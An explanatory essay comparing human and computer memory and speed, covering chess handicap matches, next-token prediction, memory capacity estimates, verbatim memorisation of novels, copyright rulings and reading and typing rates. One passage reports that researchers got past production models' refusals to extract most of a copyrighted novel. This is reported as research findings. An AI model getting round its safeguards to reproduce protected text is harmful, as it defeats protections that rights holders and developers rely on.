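# Narrow superhuman ability: the memory and speed of computers, and why they matter without general superintelligence

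## What it means to exceed people in only some abilities

A machine has superhuman ability when it performs some mental task better than people do. Computers overtook human clerks at arithmetic and record-keeping around the middle of the twentieth century, beat the world chess champion in 1997, and have since surpassed people at a growing number of other tasks. None of this required a machine that could do everything a person can. A computer may store millions of pages without error and still fail at something most people find easy, so its effect on people depends on which abilities it exceeds them in and how much the work requires those abilities.

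### Three machines

Most people cannot multiply 317 by 913, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). A pocket calculator returns 289,421 at once. His point is true of mental arithmetic, but with a pencil and a few minutes, most adults who finished school would get the same answer. The calculator would then be only slightly more accurate, though still far faster. Few people would call it intelligent for its accuracy or its speed. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies calculator software as "Narrow Non-AI" in its scheme for grading systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

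Leading chess programs have long been sure to beat any human player in an even game, so handicap games are more informative. Several programmers adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, to play without one of its knights. In 2025 this version beat Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, by 14–2 in a series of blitz games, in which each side has only a few minutes, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion with a lower rating, did better against a knight-odds version a few months earlier. He had an hour on his clock, plus thirty seconds for each move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The opponents differed, and perhaps the program's settings did too, so the difference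 in results can't be attributed to time alone. But the program's developers had already concluded from earlier matches that even strong players need long time limits to stay competitive at this handicap.

In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes a later, harsher test. The program played without its queen against opponents who were missing only a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes a side plus one second a move, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, finished ahead, 20–14. Kaufman expects the program's results to worsen noticeably with each minute added to the clock. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, but they needed more wins than losses to earn the $300 prize. The same players might have looked much stronger in a contest that rewarded avoiding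 defeat.

A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) turned this training task into a game. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses in all, predicting each token in random passages of web text before they saw it. On average they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 56% on the same data, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice hardly helped the human players. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

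The gap between models and people narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that are whole words, perhaps because people are not used to the fragments that software cuts text into. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises another doubt, that the models may win because they store more general knowledge than people do. When the original result appeared in 2022, the models were superhuman at predicting the next token, which almost nobody needs done for its own sake, but most observers placed language models below people at answering questions and writing code.

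### Task, measure, conditions and baseline

A claim of superhuman ability is incomplete unless it states the task, the conditions and the human baseline that was exceeded. The conditions include the time allowed, the cost and the tools available to each side. The baseline may be the performance of a typical adult, an expert or the best person alive.

A comparison also needs a stated measure, because two reasonable measures of the same task can reward different things. Counting correct guesses, as in the token game, ignores how confident the guesser was. Language models give a probability to every possible next token, and researchers usually score them by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂ p and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/8 every time has L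 = 3 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options.

Nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people to compare the likelihood of two candidate tokens at a time and estimated human perplexity from the ratios. The estimate assumes that all participants share one set of probabilities and bet optimally, which the researchers call questionable. People also did worse than fairly small models on this measure, so the finding is better supported than it would be by either experiment alone.

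Published comparisons have often been much looser. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores behind popular tests of language understanding in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tests, the best systems outscored people on six, but people and systems had mostly answered different questions. For one set of yes-or-no questions, the human score was based on 100 items, about 3% of what the systems answered. Some human scores came from a majority vote among several workers, and another was an average of individual scores. Workers on one reading test earned $3.60 an hour. On another, where the pay is unknown, people got 18.2% of the answers wrong, which may reflect their motivation as much as their reading ability.

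Those systems are now old, but the weakness remains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with human performance. Two other papers propose remedies. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for the designers of AI tests, gives full marks on this point only to designers who publish a human score and explain how they obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them.

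### Narrow advantage and general superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2014 as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes alongside rival ones. General superintelligence in this sense is hypothetical, and the words "virtually all" make the definition hard to meet. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They also raise the baseline from individuals to organisations, so a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

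A system has a narrow advantage when it exceeds people in only some abilities, however wide the range of tasks it can attempt. "Narrow" can also describe that range. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. A chess program is narrow in this sense because it cannot draft a letter at all, and its advantage over people is narrow too. A language model will attempt almost any task that someone can put into text, so its range is wide, but it may exceed people in only some of those tasks, in which case its advantage is still narrow.

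Morris and colleagues grade AI systems separately on generality and performance. Their generality scale has just two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels instead, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records their objection to treating generality as binary. The objection is fair, since a system's range of abilities widens by degrees. But a finer scale of generality still doesn't show how far a system exceeds people in each ability. Only measurement can settle that for the language models now in use, whose growing breadth has put the word "narrow" in dispute.

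People are an awkward standard for generality. Yampolskiy argues that humans are not general intelligences either, since no person could learn certain tasks, such as judging from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He also writes that AI need only be superior "in a few strategic domains" to be dangerous. He offers no argument for this, and it cannot be true of every set of domains, since computers have been superhuman at chess for decades without endangering anyone. Still, his claim shows that a study of narrow advantages has to find out which abilities are strategic and in what settings.

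### Cases that test the definitions

Storing information becomes an ability only when something retrieves the information and uses it. A national library holds more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it has no superhuman ability because it performs no task. A person still has to find the right page, read it and work out the answer.

A search engine is superhuman at finding documents. It takes a query and returns a ranked list of pages within a second or so, which no librarian could do across the whole web. But a traditional search engine leaves the reader to judge which page is right and to combine several into an answer. Morris and colleagues therefore give searching for information with one as an example of AI as a tool, where the person keeps full control of the task.

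A person with a calculator multiplies as accurately as the calculator alone, so the machine has no lead in accuracy once the human baseline includes the device. Morris and colleagues leave open whether human baselines should allow tools and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Genewein and colleagues note that people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then give it the task, so no machine could ever exceed them. They therefore limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. An unaided baseline suits questions about minds, as in the chess challenge, where Kaufman would have refused the prize to anyone he suspected of using a chess engine. A person with the tools they already have is a better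 baseline for questions about what a machine changes in practice.

Morris and colleagues reserve "superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. They compare their lowest grade of AI with unskilled people and the grades above it with adults who have the relevant skill, using thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. This rule works well for tracking progress, but it is too strict for questions about work or persuasion, because the person whom a system replaces or addresses is seldom the best in the world. For those questions, it is more useful to name the baseline each time, for example by saying that a system summarises contracts better than a typical adult but worse than a practising lawyer. Breadth also complicates the comparison. In the view of Genewein and colleagues, a system at expert level across many fields would arguably be a form of superintelligence even if it surpassed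 the experts in none of them, because no single person is an expert in everything.

### How a language model works

Before a language model can process a text, a program splits the text into tokens. Common words are usually one token each and rarer words are split into several, so a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had about 50,000. The model is a neural network, a very long series of simple calculations whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion.

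During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Repeating this over an enormous body of text stores knowledge in the parameters, including a great deal of grammar and fact and the exact wording of some passages. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text.

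In use, the model computes probabilities for the next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, and its size is measured in tokens. It holds the user's question, any documents that came with it, and the reply so far. Text in the window is available word for word, but it does not change the model's parameters. Once text drops out of the window, the model has no access to it unless other software saved it and puts it back. Continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience after deployment, would require more than keeping text in the window or putting it back.

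Many models also use tools. The model writes a command, an ordinary program carries it out (for example, a web search or a calculation), and the result enters the context window as more tokens. A language model with a calculator multiplies flawlessly, and so does a person with one, so a fair comparison has to state which tools each one has.

### Why memory and speed

Memory and speed are the computer's oldest advantages and the easiest to explain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, compared human abilities to a landscape and computing to water rising over it. Arithmetic and "rote memorization" were lowlands that flooded first, and social interaction was among the peaks. Declerck and colleagues likewise treat arithmetic and extreme feats of memory as tasks where machines can beat people relatively easily.

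Both advantages come from how digital computers are built. A computer stores text as discrete symbols, so copies, and copies of those copies, can be identical to the original. Storage is cheap, and an owner can buy more of it, which is not possible with a brain. Electronic circuits are also fast. Bostrom compared a neuron's peak rate of about 200 signals a second with a microprocessor's roughly two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. That ratio does not apply to whole tasks, because a brain runs billions of neurons at once.

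The remaining source of the advantage is copying, which has no human counterpart. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their hardware allows, and every copy starts with all of the model's skills, whereas a second surgeon takes as long to train as the first. Genewein and colleagues add that a computer can copy a system's memory state along with its program, so one copy's experience can pass to the rest. They expect these advantages to grow with computing power, and note that current language models already process several books in seconds.

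Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible drawback, raised by N. Lawrence. People communicate slowly, and Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world and of one another. A machine that can take in everything at high speed may need such abstractions less and so may never form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of these abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

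## Memory: how much people and machines store and recall

It is easy to measure how much a disk or memory card stores, because it has a known capacity and returns every character unchanged, but much of a language model's memory is in its parameters, which nobody can read like a page. Researchers therefore have to infer what a model stores from what it can recall, as psychologists do with people.

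### Where a language model keeps information

A system built around a language model can hold information in four places: the model's parameters, its context window, an external database, and files that the system keeps from one session to the next.

A model's stored knowledge is the information that training leaves in its parameters. The model can use this information without looking anything up. Most of it is approximate, so a model may describe a treaty correctly but get the year wrong, though it can recite some passages exactly. Stored knowledge is also hard to update. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) mentions work in which researchers traced individual facts to particular parts of a network and edited them there, but developers usually update a model by training it further or replacing it.

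Text in the context window is exact for as long as it stays there, and anyone can update it by supplying a new document. The model can still overlook a line that is plainly there.

An external database also stores text exactly. Whoever runs it can correct an entry at once, and the next search will return the corrected version. But the search is approximate. It returns passages that resemble the query and may miss the right one.

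Files kept between sessions work like a diary. The model, or the software around it, writes down a user's preferences or a summary of last week's work and loads these notes into the context window next time. The file keeps its exact wording, and a user can edit or delete it, but a summary leaves out whatever seemed unimportant at the time. These notes don't replace continual learning, which current models lack.

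Databases and files can grow as large as their owners like, and people can use them too, so the comparison with human memory is mainly about stored knowledge.

### How much an adult remembers

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated how many bits of information a normal adult retains from experience. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

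*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains Landauer's method, which treats memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. Landauer analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes or days later they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, in which even a vague memory would help. Many of the experiments also tested people who had not seen the material, to find out how many answers an intelligent person could guess.

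Information theory can convert such scores into bits. Suppose that people who read a passage answer 75% of true-or-false questions about it correctly, while people who did not read it get 50% by guessing. Each answer then carries 1 − H bits, where H is the remaining uncertainty. Here H is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81, so each question reveals about 0.19 bits of memory. Landauer divided the amount people had retained by the time they had spent on the material, and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

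At two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person would take in about 2.9 billion bits over 70 years. People also forget, so Landauer accounted for measured rates of loss from long-term memory. He also estimated how much information an adult needs to do what people do from memory. His estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, about the size of 200 novels in plain text.

According to Merkle, the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. It leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, for which Landauer did not measure a rate. It also depends on what the experimenters thought to ask, so it misses anything people remembered that was not in the test.

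Studies of behaviour suggest that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, a person who never slept or forgot anything would store about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in a century. This puts a rough ceiling on human memory of 4 gigabytes, which is little by the standards of computers. Memory champions don't take in information much faster than 10 bits a second. In 2018 the world record holder memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. The ceiling may be too low, because people might store information faster than they can show in their behaviour.

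### Why synapses give much larger numbers

The brain appears able to store far more than this. Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, and learning changes the strength of these connections. Merkle cites estimates of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain. If each one holds a few bits, the total is at least ten thousand times what Landauer found. John von Neumann's early estimate of 10²⁰ bits was larger still because he counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime, whether or not it left a trace.

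*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much information a single synapse might hold from its size, which is closely related to its strength. In brain tissue from rats, the team found single axons, the output fibres of neurons, that connected to the same dendrite, or input branch, at two or more points. These synapses shared the same history of signals, so a difference in size between them indicates how imprecisely the brain sets that size. Lower precision means that a synapse has fewer reliably distinguishable sizes and can therefore hold fewer bits.

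*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates that each dendritic spine, the small outgrowth on which many synapses sit, can store 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or between 4 and 10 distinguishable states. It also estimates that the cortex can store 1 to 1.5 × 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, one cubic millimetre could hold everything that Landauer estimated a typical adult remembers.

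The gap arises because a count of synapses gives the number of states that brain tissue could take, while Landauer counted what people could show they had retained. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* similarly distinguishes what an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could read out, which is log₂ of the number of possible states, from what a real network can store and safely retrieve through the firing of its neurons. Merkle adds that the brain is highly redundant, so many synapses may contribute nothing to capacity. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have far more hardware than the facts require.

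### How many bits a parameter holds

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained language models on synthetic facts, estimated that each parameter can store about 2 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits, with a method that involves no facts at all. (This is a different Morris from the one whose scheme grades AI systems.)

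Their method uses compression. If a model gives a token a probability of p, a compression program that uses the model can encode that token in about −log₂ p bits, the same quantity that perplexity averages. After training on a text, the model can encode it in fewer bits. But part of the saving may come from learning English, which would help with any English text, and only the rest from memorising this one. The same problem arises with single answers. A model that correctly gives 2¹⁰⁰ as 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376 may have memorised the number or calculated it.

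Morris and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training models on random data. They drew each token at random from a set of 2,048, so each token carried exactly 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carried 704. Random sequences contain no patterns, and knowing one doesn't help predict another, so any saving on them must come from memorisation. They then trained the same model on larger and larger datasets. It memorised the small ones completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the total amount memorised stopped rising. They took that plateau as the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it was about 25 million bits, equal to about 36,000 of the random sequences.

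Capacity stayed close to 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. Those models stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, so less than a quarter of the raw space held retrievable information. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The researchers describe these figures as lower bounds, since training may not find the best parameter values.

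To separate memorisation from generalisation in real text, the paper compared each model with a reference model trained on much more data. Anything the reference model could predict equally well counted as generalisation, and only the model's advantage over it counted as memorisation. A model's predictions on unseen text got worse as its dataset grew towards the model's capacity, then improved once the dataset exceeded that capacity. The paper offers the theory that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads it to general patterns. This resembles Lawrence's argument about people, although his concerned a limit on communication rather than storage.

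The figure of 3.6 bits depends on the experiment. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the same method and found about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter as much. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example consisted of four random tokens followed by one random label, and only the label counted towards the total, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token in a sequence. The models also had to learn to tell the inputs apart, but the total did not include the information this required.

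Song and Ye also trained with strong weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero, and with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. Engineers use both techniques to discourage memorisation. They did not test how much each difference contributed, but together the differences make a lower figure unsurprising. Song and Ye report the storage their models achieved under these conditions, not an upper limit for the design.

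### People and models compared

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. Models of this size exist, and the largest model with a published parameter count that Li tested has 1.6 trillion parameters.

| What is measured | Bits | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| What an adult remembers, according to Landauer | about 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
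| 10 bits a second for 100 years | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 gigabytes |
| A trillion parameters at 2 to 3.6 bits each | 2 to 3.6 × 10¹² | 250 to 450 gigabytes |
| The same parameters as raw 16-bit numbers | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2 terabytes |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses at 1.9 to 3.4 bits each | 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 to 400 terabytes |

The model's capacity is 2,000 to 3,600 times Landauer's figure and roughly 60 to 110 times the ceiling for a century of continuous intake. At the rate Song and Ye measured, it would still be nearly 800 times Landauer's figure. Measured in raw states, however, a brain has at least as much room as a trillion-parameter model and may have 200 times more. If these numbers are roughly right, the model's advantage is that it turns a larger share of its hardware into retrievable information.

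Even the comparison with Landauer is inexact. He estimated what ordinary people retained after meeting the material briefly, while Morris and colleagues measured the most a network could hold after training on the same random strings hundreds of times or more. People are very bad at memorising random strings. Landauer also left out skills, whereas a model's parameters must store grammar and reasoning as well as facts, so only part of the capacity in the table is available for knowledge about the world.

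Extrapolating to a trillion parameters adds further uncertainty. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the 3.6 figure comes from experiments with random data on models of at most 20 million, 50,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Memorisation also depends on repetition. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, and few facts on the web appear in training text that often.

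Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is not obvious which parameters to count when estimating their memory. Li found that a model's total number of parameters predicted its factual knowledge better than the number it used per token. This supports counting all of them, though it doesn't establish how many bits each one holds.

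These difficulties could change the result by a factor of ten or more in either direction. But an error of that size would not close a gap of several thousandfold, so a large model very probably stores more knowledge than any one person remembers.

### Why a model cannot store the web

Training text is larger still. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is close to the human ceiling in the table. That is one bit for every 520 tokens of training text.

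Morris and colleagues estimate that the text takes up around 7 terabytes on disk. That is less than half a byte per token, which is plausible only if the text is compressed. As plain text, the same tokens would take up closer to 60 terabytes. Even 7 terabytes is nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. A trillion-parameter model trained on the same text could hold about a fifteenth of the compressed text if it stored nothing else.

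A model of this kind can therefore keep the exact wording of only a small part of its training text, and has to rely mostly on general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large sets of text with duplicates removed, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen. Their correct completions came from good prediction, which is possible, for example, when a sentence has only one likely ending.

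### Books recalled word for word

Real training text contains many duplicates, and models can memorise heavily repeated passages almost perfectly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public parameters for memorised passages from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that circulated without permission and that several developers used for training.

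The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each point they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the 50 individual token probabilities, so a model that gives each correct token a 90% chance has only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

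To check that lucky guesses could not meet this threshold, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near 0.1%. For one of these novels, the highest odds for any of about 62,000 passages were roughly one in ten quadrillion.

Most of the models had memorised little or none of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. It had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages it could reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the *Harry Potter* book, and passages it could reproduce at least one time in a hundred covered 91%. Given only the first few words, it produced a nearly perfect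 copy of the whole novel. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, was below 0.4% in every model tested.

Capacity alone does not explain this difference, because 70 billion parameters at 2 to 3.6 bits each could hold over 100,000 novels, if a compressed novel takes up perhaps 150 kilobytes. Cooper and colleagues suspected from the start that popular books would be easier to recall because their text also appears in many other places, and they chose part of their sample with this in mind. They add that why models memorise some texts and not others is not fully understood.

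Companies add safeguards to the models they offer to the public, partly to prevent this kind of copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. Two of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, complied with a plain request to continue the *Harry Potter* novel from its opening. Their output contained 76.8% and 70.3% of the book respectively, counting only long, nearly verbatim passages.

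These two results are far from typical. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, most of them already known to be heavily memorised, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused the plain request. When the researchers got past the safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the *Harry Potter* novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4%. A refusal therefore shows little about what a model has stored. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and caution against ranking the models by these figures. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

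People can also recite whole books. Many Muslims can recite the entire Quran from memory, much more accurately than 77%. But a person needs years of deliberate effort to memorize one text, while a model memorizes several as a by-product of training, and every copy of the model can recite them.

### Whether a memorised book is a copy

Cooper and colleagues conclude that both sides in copyright cases describe language models too simply. Authors have called the models giant copying machines, and the companies have replied that they contain only statistical correlations. A model that has memorised a book may itself contain a copy in the legal sense, even if nobody ever asks for the text. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so a court could in principle order such a model destroyed.

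A German court has accepted part of this argument. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a case brought by a society of songwriters and composers, it ruled that both the text a model outputs and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

By the same date, American courts had decided two cases of this kind, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta. In both, the judge held that training a language model can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the authors had not produced convincing evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Cooper and colleagues' measurements suggest that little such evidence existed for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the named plaintiff in the second case.

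Writers whose books were heavily memorised would have more evidence to show a court. But because models memorise some books far more than others, a finding about one book may not hold for the next, which makes it harder for authors to sue as a group. Neither American judgment settles what a court should do with a model that has been shown to contain a whole novel.

### Why recall fails

A model that can recite a novel may still not know when a small museum opened. Li measured this kind of knowledge with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The questions ask for facts that nobody could deduce, such as the year an institution was founded or the title of a paper by a little-known computer scientist. Li tested 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Each tenfold increase in parameter count raised the share of correct answers by about the same number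 of percentage points.

Size accounted for about 91% of the variation between models, but even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one genuine work of a researcher whose papers had received between 10 and 50 citations.

Better training methods have not closed these gaps. Developers can fit reasoning and instruction-following into ever smaller models, and one estimate that Li discusses has ability per parameter doubling every three and a half months. A founding year cannot be compressed in the same way, because specifying one year out of about 500 takes about 9 bits, or three to five parameters at the usual estimates. Among 100 models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement in recall over time after accounting for size. The newest small models may therefore reason much better than older models of similar size but recall obscure facts no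 better.

Gaps in a model's knowledge lead to invented facts because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens whether or not it has stored the answer. If it has not, the probability is spread over many plausible years or names, and the software picks one. The result reads as fluently as a correct answer. Li's example is an annual hacking contest at his own university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had stored the fact that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen genuine titles from one year, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from several years.

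Famous facts can also displace obscure ones in a model's answers. For instance, a question about a little-known scientist may bring up details about a better-known namesake. Li cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which models hallucinated more as the competing knowledge became more popular.

Developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure, but this also suppresses some correct answers. Li warns that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of what a model has stored. His score has no penalty for wrong answers, so it measures how much a model recalls. It doesn't measure how often the model invents answers, which may matter more to a user. For medical or legal questions, a model that answers less often but is usually right when it does may be more useful than one with a larger memory.

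A model may fail to recall information it has stored unless it gets the right cue. When Cooper and colleagues gave models longer extracts from a book, up to 800 tokens instead of 50, the models could continue more of its passages. Human memory also works better with a good reminder. A failed attempt at recall is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. But the models could not continue some passages at any length of extract, including a long section of one book that Llama 3.1 70B had otherwise mostly memorised.

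A model can also miss details in its context window, even though the window holds every word exactly. For each token it produces, the model weighs the earlier tokens by how relevant they appear. In a long document, that weight is spread over many passages, and the one that matters may receive little, especially if it uses different words from the question. In early tests, models missed facts in the middle of a long text more often than facts near either end. Newer models handle long texts better, so those failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the advertised size of a context window is only the amount of text a model will accept. To judge how well a model uses that text, a test that requires it to combine scattered details is more informative than one that requires it to find a single sentence.

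### What external search repairs

Search is most useful for facts that a model recalls poorly. A database stores rare facts as reliably as famous ones, but for a model to recall a fact, the fact may have to appear many times in its training data. Li cites a study by Mallen and colleagues (2023) in which models were unreliable on less popular facts and retrieval succeeded where the models' stored knowledge failed. Search also provides information from after training ended and exact wording for quotations. If the system shows its sources, the user can check them.

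A search does not help if no page contains the answer or the page it finds is wrong. The model may also misread a correct page, or answer from stored knowledge without searching. Because an invented answer looks just like a remembered one, developers often instruct a model to search when asked certain kinds of question, no matter how probable its first answer seems.

A person with a search engine can reach the same pages as a model that can also search, so the model's larger stored knowledge gives it much less of an advantage on questions that a single page can answer. Its advantage is greater when the answer is spread over hundreds of pages, because a person could find them all but would need days to read them.

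## Speed: how fast people and machines read, write and act

A language model can read hundreds of pages in seconds but may take half a minute to answer a simple question. Whether a machine is faster than a person therefore depends on the task.

### Three measures of speed

Latency is the time from a request or event to the response. Throughput is the amount of work completed per unit of time, by one copy of a system or by many together.

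Suppose a model reasons for 30 seconds before it answers and then writes 100 tokens, or about 75 words, a second. A person starts answering after one second and speaks 160 words a minute. The person finishes a ten-word answer in about five seconds, long before the model starts writing. For an answer of 1,000 words, the model needs 43 seconds and the person more than six minutes. The model finishes first when the answer is longer than about 80 words, because its higher throughput then makes up for its higher latency.

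At 4,500 words a minute, this model writes as much as 37 very fast typists combined. Fifty such typists would outproduce one copy of it but not two. Running more copies increases the total output per minute, but this helps only if the work can be divided into parts done at the same time. It doesn't make any single copy faster, so it would not shorten the 30-second wait.

### How fast people work

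*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on about 10 bits of information a second, the figure that also gave the ceiling on human memory. Zheng and Meister converted existing measurements to bits rather than running new experiments. The measurements span most of a century and come from sources including laboratory tests, memory contests and video games.

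The conversion to bits starts from an observer's uncertainty about what a person will do next. If the possible actions have probabilities pᵢ, the uncertainty is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Ten equally likely actions give about 3.3 bits. But H depends on how finely the observer divides the actions. If pressing the same key a millisecond later counted as a different action, H would grow with the precision of the stopwatch.

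Zheng and Meister avoid this by specifying a task. When a typist copies a manuscript, the choice of keys matters, but the force and exact timing don't. The information rate is then H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is the uncertainty about the actions that matter and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the typist has done so far. For a flawless typist, H(A|C) is zero because the manuscript determines every key.

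An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random characters, which suggests that they rely on this predictability. A speaker at 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for a talk, conveys about 13 bits a second.

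Fingers and voices might limit how fast people perform, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. One player who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in roughly 12 bits a second. Competitors in memory contests take in 5 bits a second when memorising binary digits and 18 when memorising a shuffled pack of cards. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft reach 1,000 actions a minute in the most intense battles, or at most about 17 bits a second. Programs can act so much faster that organisers slow them to a human rate when they play against people.

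The figure of 10 bits a second is best taken as an order of magnitude, because some of the published values are well above it. They include 30 to 50 bits a second for recognising objects, 39 for speech, from an analysis of 17 languages, and 28 to 45 for reading. The reading figure is based on eye movements. Readers pause for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters each time, which works out at 340 to 540 words a minute. Yet Zheng and Meister also report that speed readers can triple their rate to 700 words a minute, with some loss of comprehension. That implies a normal rate of about 230 words a minute, or 19 bits a second.

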